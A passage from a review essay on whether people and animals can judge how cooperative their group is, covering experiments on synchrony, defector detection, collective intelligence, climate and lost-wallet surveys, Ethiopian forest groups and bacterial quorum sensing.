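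*Work together, move together* (Scheer, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cooperating makes people synchronise. Pairs of strangers spent ten minutes on jigsaw puzzles, either together or separately, and then jumped on trampolines facing each other. On a scale from −1 to 1, synchrony averaged 0.36 in pairs who had worked together and 0.10 in those who had worked separately. The difference is large (0.85 standard deviations) but comes from only 32 pairs. When Scheer and colleagues took account of how well the partners had expected to get on before they started, those expectations predicted synchrony and the effect of working together was no longer significant.

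So synchrony may mainly show that people like each other. Doing a jigsaw with someone also involves no sacrifice, which makes it a poor stand-in for contributing to a shared pot.

People can also be in time with each other without paying attention to each other. In *Rhythms of interaction*, Hamilton, Southgate and colleagues (2026) reserve "true synchronization" for rhythms that lock together because people influence each other. They call it entrainment when an outside signal, such as a musical beat, drives everyone's behaviour. The two are often hard to tell apart even in an experiment, so a casual observer would probably confuse them.

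Much of this research is on pairs, and it isn't obvious what synchrony looks like in a larger group. Zimmermann and colleagues (2018) point out that everyone might move in unison, or patterns of movement might recur among the members at different times. Someone looking only for unison would miss the second kind.

In *Collective directional movement and the perception of social cohesion* (2020), how close two people were as they moved together was a better predictor of how cohesive they seemed than their synchrony was, so synchrony isn't always the cue observers rely on most. But a cohesive group isn't necessarily cooperative, because its members can still free ride.

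### Past behaviour, situations and personal traits

Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser review a much wider range of cues, mostly from studies of single partners. They sort the cues into behavioural (what someone has done), situational (the circumstances of the decision) and personal (what someone is like).

| Cue | Does it predict cooperation? | What do people expect? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: cooperated before | Yes | More cooperation |
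| Behavioural: punished a selfish person | Yes, but helping the victim predicts it better | More trustworthiness |
| Situational: cooperating brings larger mutual benefits | Yes | More cooperation |
| Situational: has to decide quickly | Evidence is mixed | An extreme choice, in either direction |
| Personal: gender | Inconsistently | More cooperation from women |
| Personal: attractiveness | No evidence that it does | More cooperation from attractive people |
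| Personal: wealth | Evidence conflicts | Evidence conflicts |

Rossetti and colleagues conclude that people use behavioural and situational cues fairly accurately but often misjudge personal ones. People can pick up on quite subtle behavioural cues. In one experiment the paper cites, participants correctly expected someone who helped without checking the exact cost to be more trustworthy than someone who checked.

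The review counts three things as evidence of perceived cooperativeness: an explicit estimate, choosing someone as a partner, and sending someone money in a trust game. The last two are less direct evidence. Someone might choose an attractive partner without believing that the partner is more cooperative, so studies that use partner choice could exaggerate how much people mistake attractiveness for a sign of cooperativeness.

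Situational cues come from the game rather than the group, but past behaviour can show that one group is more cooperative than another. A group's last total is a behavioural cue summed over its members.

Rossetti and colleagues also find that people use other cues less once they can see how someone has behaved, which fits the results of Junikka and colleagues' experiment with sorted groups.

### Predictions after a short conversation

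Face-to-face conversation gives people more cues than a description does. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, strangers talked in threes for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. They predicted each other's choices better than chance. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar experiments and combines their results with those of the original and two earlier replications. People often talked in small groups, but each prediction was about one partner.

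Across the six experiments, the odds that someone predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner was a cooperator as when the partner was a defector, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. To see what this means as a hit rate, suppose that half of all partners cooperate and that a person expects cooperation from 50 percent of the defectors. An odds ratio of 2.19 means that the person expects it from about 69 percent of the cooperators:

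correct predictions = 0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 50% = about 59%

Guessing at random would be right 50 percent of the time, so people have some ability but make a lot of mistakes. The conversations may have been more informative than this, because Sparks and colleagues left out players who announced that they would defect, and those players' partners always believed them and were right.

Results varied a lot between experiments. The odds ratios in Sparks and colleagues' own three were 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00, where 1 is chance. The experiment that found no accuracy had the largest conversations, of three or four people. This fits Frank and colleagues' suggestion that people judge each other less well when they have to divide their attention, although one small experiment is weak evidence for it. If the suggestion is right, judging each member separately would work worst in the larger groups where a member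 most needs a shortcut.

People can have a high hit rate without judging well. In the experiment that found no accuracy, players who already knew each other got 70 percent of their predictions right, but chance would have given 74.5 percent. When most people cooperate and most are predicted to, many predictions are right by chance.

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, got a different result when people didn't know a game was coming. Students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes. Each then played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, and guessed what those two had done to the guesser and to each other. Other people watched a video of the conversation and guessed too. Every correct guess earned a dollar.

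| Who guessed | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Players, about choices affecting themselves | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Players, about the other two | 54.4% | 56.6% |
| Viewers who learned of the game after the video | 55.7% | 51.4% |
| Viewers who knew of the game beforehand | 51.8% | 50.3% |

Only the viewers who hadn't known about the game came close to beating chance reliably, and their advantage came entirely from guesses about the opposite sex, a result Manson and colleagues had not predicted. Players' guesses about how others would treat them matched how they had treated those others 87 percent of the time. They guessed after choosing, so some may have been justifying the choice they had just made.

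The announcement probably explains part of the difference between the two sets of results. People who know that a game is coming can ask each other about it and listen for false promises. But Manson and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that found some accuracy with unannounced games, so the announcement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In Manson and colleagues' experiment, 66 percent of the choices were cooperative. Someone who always guessed "cooperate" would have been right 66 percent of the time, much more often than any of the four kinds of guesser. Knowing how cooperative the players were overall was more useful for predicting an individual's choice than talking to that person for ten minutes.

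### Judging strangers from their faces

Lohse and colleagues' participants did no better than chance when they saw only a photograph. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) got a similar result in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, where they paid students for good judgements. In one study 131 students decided whether to trust strangers, and in another 266 predicted how trustworthy strangers would be. Neither the decisions nor the predictions were related to how the strangers actually behaved, whether or not the photographs were cropped.

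Schniter and Shields (2024) are more optimistic in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*. They filmed 94 players just before each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then asked 422 people online to guess every player's choice. Each rater saw either a silent clip of two or three seconds, a still from the clip, only the player's gender, or only an identification number.

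In the first round, raters who saw the players were more accurate than those who didn't, on two of Schniter and Shields's three measures. Raters who saw clips were no more accurate than those who saw stills. Part of the advantage may have come from gender, since raters who had only a number couldn't tell which players were women. In this game 86 percent of women cooperated in the first round, compared with 61 percent of men. Raters in every condition became more accurate in the second round, once they had seen what the players did in the first.

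Schniter and Shields also asked the raters about the players as a group, before the raters judged any individual. On average, raters thought that 54 percent of the players had cooperated in the first round, but 74.5 percent had. They correctly believed that women cooperated more than men, but underestimated both rates by about 20 percentage points.

The raters' guesses were closer for the second round, when they expected 58.8 percent of players to cooperate and 53.2 percent did. Their guess for the first round was almost the same, at 58.7 percent. They may have foreseen that cooperation would fall from the level they had just seen, or they may have kept their original view of people while the players' behaviour moved towards it.

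People readily infer character from faces, even if faces reveal little about it. Cook, Eggleston and Over argue in *The cultural learning account of first impressions* that people learn to associate certain faces with certain traits, often from cultural messages. Many people could therefore share the same associations even if they are inaccurate.

### Seeing the average of a crowd

Someone who judges single faces badly might still judge a crowd well. People can see the average of a set at a glance, an ability vision researchers call ensemble perception. It works for simple features, such as the size of circles, and for the expressions on a crowd's faces or the direction the crowd is walking.

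An average can be easier to judge than a single face, as in the earlier study of facial expressions, because errors can cancel out. If an observer sees one face as slightly happier than it is and another as slightly sadder, the average of the two may be about right. When the errors are independent, averaging four judgements halves the typical error.

Averaging might therefore make even weak impressions of people useful. Suppose again that someone expects cooperation from 69 percent of cooperators and 50 percent of defectors. On average, this person would expect cooperation from 65 percent of a group in which 80 percent of members cooperate, and from 54 percent of a group in which 20 percent do. With four groupmates, changing one's mind about a single person changes the estimate by 25 points, so this 11-point gap would be hard to tell from chance. With 100 people, chance would typically change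 the estimate by only about 5 points, and the gap would start to be noticeable.

This calculation assumes a short conversation with each of the 100 people, which takes much longer than a glance. It also assumes that the observer's errors about different people are independent. If an observer trusts attractive people too much, a crowd of attractive people will seem more cooperative than it is, however large it is. And if photographs contain no information about who cooperates, averaging a hundred of them won't show how cooperative the crowd is, even if the observer sees the average face perfectly.

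Observers form impressions of a group's social qualities from what its members visibly do. In Duan and colleagues' study of cartoon characters, the norm people judged was a way of moving, so they could see it. In the animated public goods game, observers had to infer generosity from timing. To find out whether such inferences are accurate, researchers could film real groups as they contribute, hide the amounts, and compare observers' estimates with what each group gave.

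## Tests of whether socially perceptive members make better groups

If people who are good at reading others can also tell what their group is like, groups with more such people might work together better. Psychologists have tested part of this idea by measuring how well people recognise emotions, putting them in small groups, and scoring the groups on puzzles, brainstorming and other joint tasks. None of these tasks is a public goods game, so the results are only indirect evidence about group cooperativeness.

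### One score for a whole group

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups, in two studies with 699 participants in total. In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours, solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making joint moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did a broader range of tasks.

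The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a single weighted average of the task scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between groups. If there are k tasks and every two tasks have the same correlation r, the share of the variance it captures is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first study had five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28, so the formula gives 42 percent. The actual figure was 43 percent, and it was 44 percent in the second study. Tests of individual intelligence typically give 30 to 50 percent. Five unrelated tasks would give 20 percent, and chance correlations could raise that to about 28 percent, so these figures are less impressive than they sound. Still, groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others.

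A group's score on this factor is called its collective intelligence. In the first study, this score correlated at 0.52 with how well the group later played checkers against a computer, compared with 0.18 for the members' average intelligence.

Woolley and colleagues measured social perceptiveness with the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, which has 36 photographs that show only a person's eyes. For each one, the test-taker chooses which of four words, such as "guilt" or "curiosity", best describes the person's state of mind. Across the two studies, a group's collective intelligence correlated at 0.26 with its members' average score on the eyes test and at 0.15 with their average intelligence. Among the groups that wore badges recording who was speaking, those in which a few people dominated the conversation tended to have lower collective intelligence, with a correlation of −0.41.

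The eyes test therefore accounts for about 7 percent of the differences between groups, and average intelligence for about 2 percent. Both effects are small, and the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

### Groups whose members can't see each other

In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (2014), Engel, Woolley and colleagues tested whether the eyes test still predicts a group's performance when its members can't read each other's eyes. They put 272 people into 68 groups of four. Members of 32 groups sat around a small table. In the other 36 groups, members sat scattered around a large room, didn't know who their teammates were, and communicated only by text chat. Each group spent about an hour on tasks such as solving a Sudoku, remembering details of a video and copying out a text together.

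A single factor accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the face-to-face groups and 41 percent in the online groups. Scores on the eyes test correlated with this factor about equally in both, at 0.53 and 0.55. With so few groups, the true correlations could be from about 0.2 to 0.7.

Engel and colleagues conclude that the eyes test measures a general ability to reason about other minds, which also helps people infer what others leave unsaid in a chat. But people who score well may just be good with words. That would help them choose between the test's fairly subtle descriptions and work in the online groups, which did everything in writing. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites research that found the test measures a mixture of emotion perception, vocabulary and empathy. Engel and colleagues' analysis doesn't adjust for members' vocabulary or intelligence.

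Perceptive members may also help by getting people to talk. Groups that communicated more scored higher. When Engel and colleagues adjusted for how much and how evenly each group communicated, the effect of eyes-test scores fell from 0.52 to 0.26 standard deviations in face-to-face groups and from 0.55 to 0.38 in online ones.

### Is there really a general factor?

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reexamined six samples and concluded that the collective intelligence factor explains little of the variation in many of the tasks. In Woolley and colleagues' first study, for example, collective intelligence had a correlation of 0.86 with groups' results on visual puzzles but only 0.38 with their results in brainstorming. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation it accounted for, which was 74 percent for the puzzles and 14 percent for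 brainstorming. Even the 14 percent is too high, because the brainstorming result is itself part of the collective intelligence score.

Credé and Howardson also argue that the tasks might correlate for reasons that have nothing to do with a group's general ability. Some groups may simply not try. Suppose that results on different tasks are otherwise unrelated, but one group in ten makes no effort and scores two standard deviations lower on everything. The correlation between any two tasks would then be:

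(0.1 × 0.9 × 2²) / (1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 2²) = 0.26

That is close to the 0.28 in Woolley and colleagues' first study.

Their other explanation is that groups are made up of individuals, whose results on different tasks are correlated. If a group's score on each task were just the average of its members' individual scores, scores on different tasks would correlate as strongly across randomly formed groups as they do across individuals. A general factor would then appear even if the members never spoke to each other.

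Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted how strongly the factor relates to the tasks. They said the data don't support the idea that effort or members' abilities had inflated the correlations, but agreed that the measures need improving.

Differences in effort get in the way of measuring ability but not of measuring cooperation, because working hard on a dull typing task is a small sacrifice a member makes for the group. If effort does explain part of the factor, part of what these researchers call collective intelligence is group cooperativeness. Engel and colleagues found that groups scored lower when one or two members wrote most of the shared text. The others may have been free riding, or a confident member may have taken over.

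*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) has the largest dataset, pooled from 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that the average correlation between tasks in this dataset was 0.27 and the factor accounted for 44 percent of the variance. Both figures are almost the same as in 2010, but a larger sample can't by itself show whether the correlations come from the group or from its members' abilities.

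In Riedl and colleagues' analysis, the way a group worked together best predicted its collective intelligence, followed by its members' individual skill and its composition. According to a Carnegie Mellon University press release, the way a group worked together was about twice as important as individual skill, and composition included social perceptiveness. Individual skill therefore did at least as well as the category that includes social perceptiveness, although average intelligence had looked like the weaker predictor in 2010.

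Rowe and colleagues object that Riedl and colleagues pooled only studies that used their own online set of tasks, and left out other published studies, most of which had reached different conclusions. In *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, for example, Barlow reports failing to find the factor in online groups. Two of the factor's original supporters have since proposed a more complicated structure. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley analysed 22 studies with the same totals and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

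### The case for individual intelligence

Bates and Gupta tried to replicate the 2010 results in three studies with 312 people, reported in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). They found that members' individual intelligence explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups, a correlation of about 0.9, compared with 0.15 in the 2010 results. On this account, a group does well on many tasks because its members are clever, and no separate group ability is needed to explain its performance.

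The choice of tasks may explain part of this disagreement. Rowe and colleagues gave 85 students in 29 groups tasks that were closer to an ordinary intelligence test, including vocabulary questions and matrix puzzles, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Members' average intelligence correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on the puzzles, but only at 0.24 with its total score. Woolley and colleagues' groups also solved matrix puzzles, but there the correlation was 0.19. Even with so few groups, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so something besides the choice of tasks must also have differed between the studies.

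| Correlation with the group's score | Groups | Average intelligence | Eyes test | Uneven talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues | 192 | 0.15 | 0.26 | −0.41 |
| Engel and colleagues, face to face | 32 | – | 0.53 | −0.30 |
| Engel and colleagues, online | 36 | – | 0.55 | −0.41 |
| Rowe and colleagues | 29 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Rowe and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is little or no relationship between the eyes test and collective intelligence. Their correlation is almost the same as the one from 2010, and it is not significant only because they had 29 groups. Their result for uneven talking is harder to reconcile with the earlier ones because it is in the opposite direction.

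They also found that a model with two factors, one for acquired knowledge and one for reasoning and similar abilities, fitted their data better than a model with one. But neither model fitted well, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) provides a better test of whether social perceptiveness matters after accounting for intelligence. In the study, 105 pairs of Australian students did three tasks with right answers: choosing a product that met a customer's requirements, solving arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer, and completing matrix puzzles. The members' average intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's collective intelligence. On two of the tasks, partners answered each question alone before answering it together, so a clever partner could pass on the answer.

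The students took a different emotion test, in which the top and bottom halves of a face showed different emotions and they had to name the emotion in one half. Pairs who did better on this test had higher collective intelligence. The effect fell from 0.39 to 0.22 standard deviations after adjusting for intelligence, confidence, working memory and personality, but remained statistically significant. This is better evidence than the eyes test provides, although the study measured individual intelligence with just one test, so some of the remaining effect could reflect intelligence. Taking equal turns made no detectable difference, and the pairs who gained most from working together took turns less equally than the lowest-scoring pairs.

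### What members know about their own group

Perceptive people might improve groups without being able to tell how cooperative a group is. Someone who scores well on the eyes test can see that a teammate looks puzzled and might explain the task again, which requires no judgment of the group as a whole. To estimate the group's cooperativeness, they would have to either judge from such signs how willing each teammate is to make an effort and combine these judgments, or judge the whole group at once, as people do when they see the average expression of a crowd.

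The experiments that ask people to predict each other's choices after a conversation, or pay them to guess their groupmates' contributions, come closer to measuring this. Researchers could give the players in these experiments the eyes test and check whether high scorers guess more accurately than equally intelligent players who score lower.

Some research on collective intelligence does ask members about the group itself. Rowe and colleagues' students rated how cohesive their group felt. Their ratings were lower in groups where some members took many more speaking turns than others (r = −0.57), so their impressions did follow something an outsider could measure. But Rowe and colleagues report more than a hundred correlations, so this one might not hold up in another sample. Cohesion was almost unrelated to the group's score, and Woolley and colleagues also found that it didn't predict collective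 intelligence.

In the study of pairs, each partner privately rated how likely the pair's joint answer was to be correct. This is an estimate of how well the group is doing, and it can be compared with the truth:

| Task | Average confidence in the joint answer | Joint answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | 89% | 74% |
| Arithmetic problems | 84% | 70% |
| Matrix puzzles | 77% | 80% |

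More confident pairs also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85 between the factors for confidence and collective intelligence. So the students, like the players in Zurich who guessed their groupmates' contributions, were often too optimistic but had some idea of how their group compared with others.

They may not have learned this by observing their partner, though. The best predictor of a pair's confidence was how confident its members had been when working alone. Scores on the emotion test no longer predicted the pair's confidence after adjusting for individual intelligence and confidence. A student who felt sure of an answer could rate the pair highly without judging their partner at all.

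## Surveys and field studies in real communities

Four players in a group contribution game can learn how cooperative their group is from the last round's total, but nobody gets such a total for a city or a country. People still have views about whether their fellow citizens would pay for a common cause or return a lost wallet, and researchers can compare those views with what the citizens say or do.

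### Giving up income for the climate

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would contribute 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. They also asked them to guess how many of 100 other respondents in the same country would be willing to contribute that amount. Worldwide, 69 percent said they would contribute, but the average guess about others was 43 percent.

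The average guess was too low in all 125 countries, although in one the difference could be due to chance. Among individual respondents, 81 percent guessed too low for their country, and 73 percent were more than 10 points too low. Psychologists call this systematic misjudgment of each other's attitudes pluralistic ignorance.

The average guess was too low even in the 11 countries where no more than half the respondents were willing to contribute. So the error can't come only from people who have no idea and say something close to 50, though such guesses may be part of the reason when the truth is 69. People who assume that others are like themselves wouldn't produce this error either. If everyone who was willing guessed 100 and everyone who was unwilling guessed 0, the average guess would be 69, which is right.

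A bigger problem is that the 69 percent only told an interviewer they would pay. Some of them probably wouldn't pay every month, and a respondent who guessed 43 percent may have been counting only those who would. In an American sample, people who said they would give 1 percent did donate 43 percent more to a climate charity than those who said they wouldn't, but this doesn't show that 69 percent would pay. In Weber and colleagues' experiment, which used real money, students guessed too high, not too low. So part of the climate gap may be the difference between what people say and what they do.

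Average guesses did tend to be higher in countries where more people were willing to contribute (a correlation of 0.73). The share willing to contribute ranged from 30 to 93 percent across countries. Individuals who guessed 10 percentage points higher were 4.6 percentage points more likely to be willing to contribute. This could be because people cooperate when they expect others to, or because they assume that others are like them.

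### Lost wallets

Researchers can use lost wallets to compare people's expectations with their behaviour. In the largest experiment, reported in *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at public and private institutions in 40 countries. The people who took them contacted the owner about 51 percent of the wallets that contained money and 40 percent of those that didn't.

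*Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025), compares these results with a 2019 survey in which people rated how likely a stranger would be to return their wallet. On average, wallets with money were returned 1.8 times as often as respondents expected. The chapter also reports smaller experiments in which researchers dropped wallets in North American cities.

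| Where | Expected return by a stranger | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 23% | over 80% |
| 20 North American cities | 34% (United States), 39% (Canada) | about 67% |
| Denmark, Norway and Sweden | 47% | 81% |
| Other countries | 28% | 47% |

Helliwell and colleagues conclude that people are far too pessimistic about each other. But the expected rates from the 2019 survey are less precise than they look. Respondents could answer only "not at all likely", "somewhat likely" or "very likely", which the researchers counted as 0, 50 and 100 percent. Someone who thinks 70 percent of strangers would return a wallet might well answer "somewhat likely" and so seem 20 points more pessimistic than they are. The question was also about a stranger who finds a wallet, whereas the people in the 40-country experiment were employees at work, who may feel more obliged to act.

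People sound much less pessimistic when they guess in percentages. In one survey, respondents predicted on average that people would return 65 percent of wallets with some money in them, and a sample of 279 economists predicted 69 percent. Both figures are above the 51 percent actually returned across the 40 countries. The comparison is rough, because the respondents may have been thinking of a more honest country than average, but it suggests that the size of the error depends a lot on how the question is asked.

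Cohn and colleagues found that in virtually all countries, people were more likely to return a wallet if it contained more money. Both the ordinary respondents and the economists had expected fewer returns when a wallet held a large sum.

As with the climate, expectations were more accurate about how countries ranked than about the level of returns. The correlation between expected and actual returns across the 40 countries was 0.62. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues likewise found, in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, that answers to survey questions about trust in people in general were strongly correlated with how often people reported the wallets.

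However, these correlations are between national averages, so they are weak evidence of how much any one person knows. According to Helliwell and colleagues, differences between countries account for only 8 percent of the variation in individuals' answers about strangers. Most of the variation is between people in the same country, who are all judging the same population. Averaging about a thousand answers removes much of this disagreement, so a national average can be informative even if a single citizen's answer isn't.

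A country can also be cooperative in one way and not in another. Finland ranks 5th for how likely people think a stranger is to return a lost wallet, but 96th for the share of people who helped a stranger in the past month. Helliwell and colleagues suggest that Finland's public services leave fewer strangers in need of help. Someone who judged Finns by how often they help strangers would expect too few of them to return a lost wallet.

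### What people know about their own contacts

People seem to do better when they report on others they know. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, added questions about social contacts to polls before the 2016 American and 2017 French presidential elections. Participants estimated what percentage of their contacts would vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate. In one of the American polls, contacts were the friends, relatives, colleagues and other acquaintances a participant had communicated with in the past month.

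In France, the averages of these reports predicted the result better than participants' own voting intentions did, in both rounds. In the United States, they predicted the vote shares of all the candidates better, but the gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump worse. In both countries they predicted turnout better. The turnout result is the closest to group cooperativeness, because voting takes some effort and a single vote hardly ever decides an election.

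The reports also helped predict results in individual states. A University of Southern California poll had only about 44 participants per state, but their answers about their contacts indicated the right winner in 77 percent of states, compared with 61 percent for answers about their own intentions. In a second poll the gap was much smaller, 67 percent to 65. Averages of about 3,000 state polls were right in 90 percent of states, but in the 11 swing states they did worse than the answers about contacts.

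The California participants also estimated each candidate's chance of winning, on average giving Clinton 53 percent and Trump 43 percent. But when the researchers added up by state how the same poll's participants said their contacts would vote, Trump won the Electoral College, as he did in the election. Galesic and colleagues argue that people know their contacts from direct experience but must rely on second-hand information, such as mistaken media forecasts, to judge the whole population.

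These questions may also work for reasons other than direct experience. Some people may find it easier to say that their friends support an unpopular candidate than to admit that they themselves do. Each participant also reports on many people, which in effect makes the sample larger.

*Asking about social circles improves election predictions even with many political parties* (2022) found that asking people how their contacts would vote also predicted Dutch and Swedish elections better than asking how they would vote themselves. After the 2020 American election, however, Galesic wrote that questions about contacts and expected state winners had wrongly pointed to a narrow Trump victory in the Electoral College, although their average error across states was lower than that of the traditional question about people's own intentions.

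A pollster can average the reports of thousands of people, but each voter has only one set of contacts, who tend to be similar to the voter. In August 2016, future Trump voters said that about 68 percent of their contacts agreed with them, and future Clinton voters said 71 percent. Just after the election, 42 percent of Trump voters and 30 percent of Clinton voters said that at least nine out of ten of their contacts agreed with them. Voters who treated such contacts as a sample of the country would greatly overestimate how many people agreed with them, even if they described their contacts' views perfectly.

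### Right about the neighbours, wrong about the village

Suppose ten households live in a ring around a pond, and each knows only its two neighbours. Households 1 to 6 contribute to the upkeep of the village well, and households 7 to 10 don't. Each household reports correctly on its neighbours.

| Households | Share of their neighbours who contribute |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 100% |
| 1, 6, 7 and 10 | 50% |
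| 8 and 9 | 0% |

The true share is 60 percent. If each household assumes that the village is like its neighbours, all ten are wrong, and six of them are wrong by at least 40 points. But the average of their reports is exactly right:

(4 × 100% + 4 × 50% + 2 × 0%) / 10 = 60%

This works because every household has two neighbours and so appears in exactly two reports. A pollster who asked all ten households would learn the truth, although no single household knows it.

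In this village, contributors estimate on average that 83 percent of households contribute, while free riders estimate 25 percent. The estimates can differ this much because contributors and free riders have different neighbours. The gap doesn't have to mean that people contribute because they expect others to, or that they assume others are like themselves. In the climate survey, the link between people's own willingness and their guesses about others could partly have the same cause.

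The ring can't explain why people are too pessimistic on average, because its errors cancel out. They stop cancelling out if some people are much more visible than others. For example, a village of eleven might have one free rider, whom everybody knows, and ten contributors, who each know only the free rider and one other contributor. Each contributor sees a contribution rate of 50 percent, and the free rider sees 100 percent. The average of what they see is about 55 percent, although the true rate is 91 percent.

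News coverage could have a similar effect across a whole country. The researchers who ran the climate survey suggest that the media give too much attention to a sceptical minority, and that people may mistake slow progress on climate change for a lack of public support. The survey didn't test either explanation.

### Forest groups in Ethiopia

Neighbours who manage a forest together can observe much more about each other than citizens of a country can. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) studied 49 such groups in Ethiopia. Members can graze cattle in their group's forest, but the cattle eat young trees that the forest needs to renew itself. A member who grazes more cattle gets the whole benefit and shares the damage with everyone else. The local forest administration counts the young trees and charges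 higher rent to groups that have fewer.

The researchers used a one-round, two-player game to measure members' willingness to cooperate. Each player had six one-birr notes, about a day's wage in total, and each note put into the pot returned 0.75 birr to each player. As in Zurich, players said how much they would give for each amount the other might give. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests. Conditional cooperators also spent more time monitoring the forest, which Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld identify as a key way they get others to cooperate.

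A later paper on the same forest programme complicates this result. Rustagi, in *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*, looked at 51 groups, of which 46 percent had written rules that banned grazing for two to five months a year. Conditional cooperators made no difference in groups without such rules:

| Type of group | Young trees per hectare |
|---|---|
| Neither a majority of conditional cooperators nor grazing rules | 48 |
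| Majority of conditional cooperators only | 48 |
| Grazing rules only | 63 |
| Both | about 98 |

The difference between 48 and 63 could be due to chance. Nobody assigned people or rules to groups at random, so groups with both might also have had better land. But the combination was associated with more young broadleaf trees, especially a species cattle particularly like, and not with more young conifers, which cattle avoid. Better land would probably have helped the conifers too.

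So the mix of people in a group affects how well it does, at least if the group has rules that its members can enforce. This could happen even if no member knew how many of the others were conditional cooperators. Someone on patrol who finds a neighbour's cows among the young trees can report the neighbour without forming any view of how cooperative the group is.

Rustagi also reports what members believed. Conditional cooperators in groups with grazing rules were almost certain that anyone who damaged the forest would be punished, while those in groups without rules put the chance at 47 percent. They put the likelihood of such damage at 36 percent, compared with 76 percent in groups without rules. In the game, they expected their partner to give about 20 percentage points more, even though the game had no punishment. They also spent twice as long monitoring the forest as those in groups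 without rules.

These beliefs seem to have some basis in fact. Groups whose members expected more from their partners in the game also tended to have more young trees. But members could also see the forest, so someone who noticed plenty of young trees might have concluded that people were behaving well. Others may have become optimistic just because there was a rule. A direct test would compare each member's guess in the game with what the rest of the group gave.

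### Telling people the truth about others

If pessimism makes people less willing to cooperate, correcting it should make them more willing. The climate survey gives a rough idea of how much. The average guess was 26 points too low, and each extra point went with a 0.46-point increase in a person's own chance of being willing:

26 × 0.46 = about 12 points

If the link existed only because beliefs affect willingness, correcting the error would therefore raise the share of willing people from 69 to about 81 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the link must come from people who assume that others are like them or who have like-minded contacts.

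Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) tested this with an experiment in the United States, reported in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*. According to IZA's *How social norms affect people’s willingness to fight climate change* (2021), they asked 8,000 adults to divide 450 dollars between themselves and a charity. Participants greatly underestimated how many Americans try to protect the climate and how many think others should. Their beliefs about these norms predicted their donations about as well as their moral values or preferences such as patience did.

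Correcting the misperceptions made people more willing to act. The journal version of *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* also reports more support for climate policies, with the strongest effects among sceptics. Because the researchers changed what people knew, the result can't come from generous people assuming that others are generous, so it is much better evidence that beliefs matter than the correlation in the global survey.

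ECONtribute's *Social Norms Influence Willingness To Protect the Climate* (2021) goes further and says that people contribute little because they underestimate others. The experiment shows that beliefs are one cause, but people may also give little because they would rather keep their money. Information about others could also raise contributions without changing anyone's view of the group. A high figure may act as an anchor, like the irrelevant numbers in Katuščák and Miklánek's experiment. Someone who learns that most people approve of climate action may also give more because it now seems proper.

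Dividing 450 dollars is also a single decision, whereas the global survey asked about giving up income every month. The effect of a correction may fade over months. The Zurich students gave less weight to older information when they revised their beliefs. If people revise their views of a country in the same way, someone who hears the true figure once but keeps seeing the same contacts and news may gradually become pessimistic again.

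Corrections may also matter less in small groups like those in Junikka and colleagues' experiment, because members could soon see for themselves how cooperative the others were. Citizens of a large country can't, so they have more to learn from an accurate figure.

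## Experiments and field studies on animals and bacteria

Animals can't report how cooperative they think their group is, so researchers infer what an animal responds to from its behaviour. They usually change something about its companions and watch whether it helps more or less. The cases below start with bacteria, which respond only to the concentration of a chemical, and end with monkeys, which may combine signals from dozens of groupmates. There is often a simpler explanation than an animal judging how cooperative its group is. It might recognise one particular companion, have learned to associate a situation with food (conditioning), or just be in a more active or sociable state (arousal).

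### Bacteria that respond to the share of cooperators

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects people with cystic fibrosis, can feed on protein by releasing an enzyme that digests it outside the cell. Making the enzyme uses a cell's energy and resources, but nearby cells can take up the digested protein even if they made none of the enzyme, so the enzyme is a public good. The bacteria control enzyme production by quorum sensing, in which cells release a signal molecule and change their behaviour when enough of it builds up.

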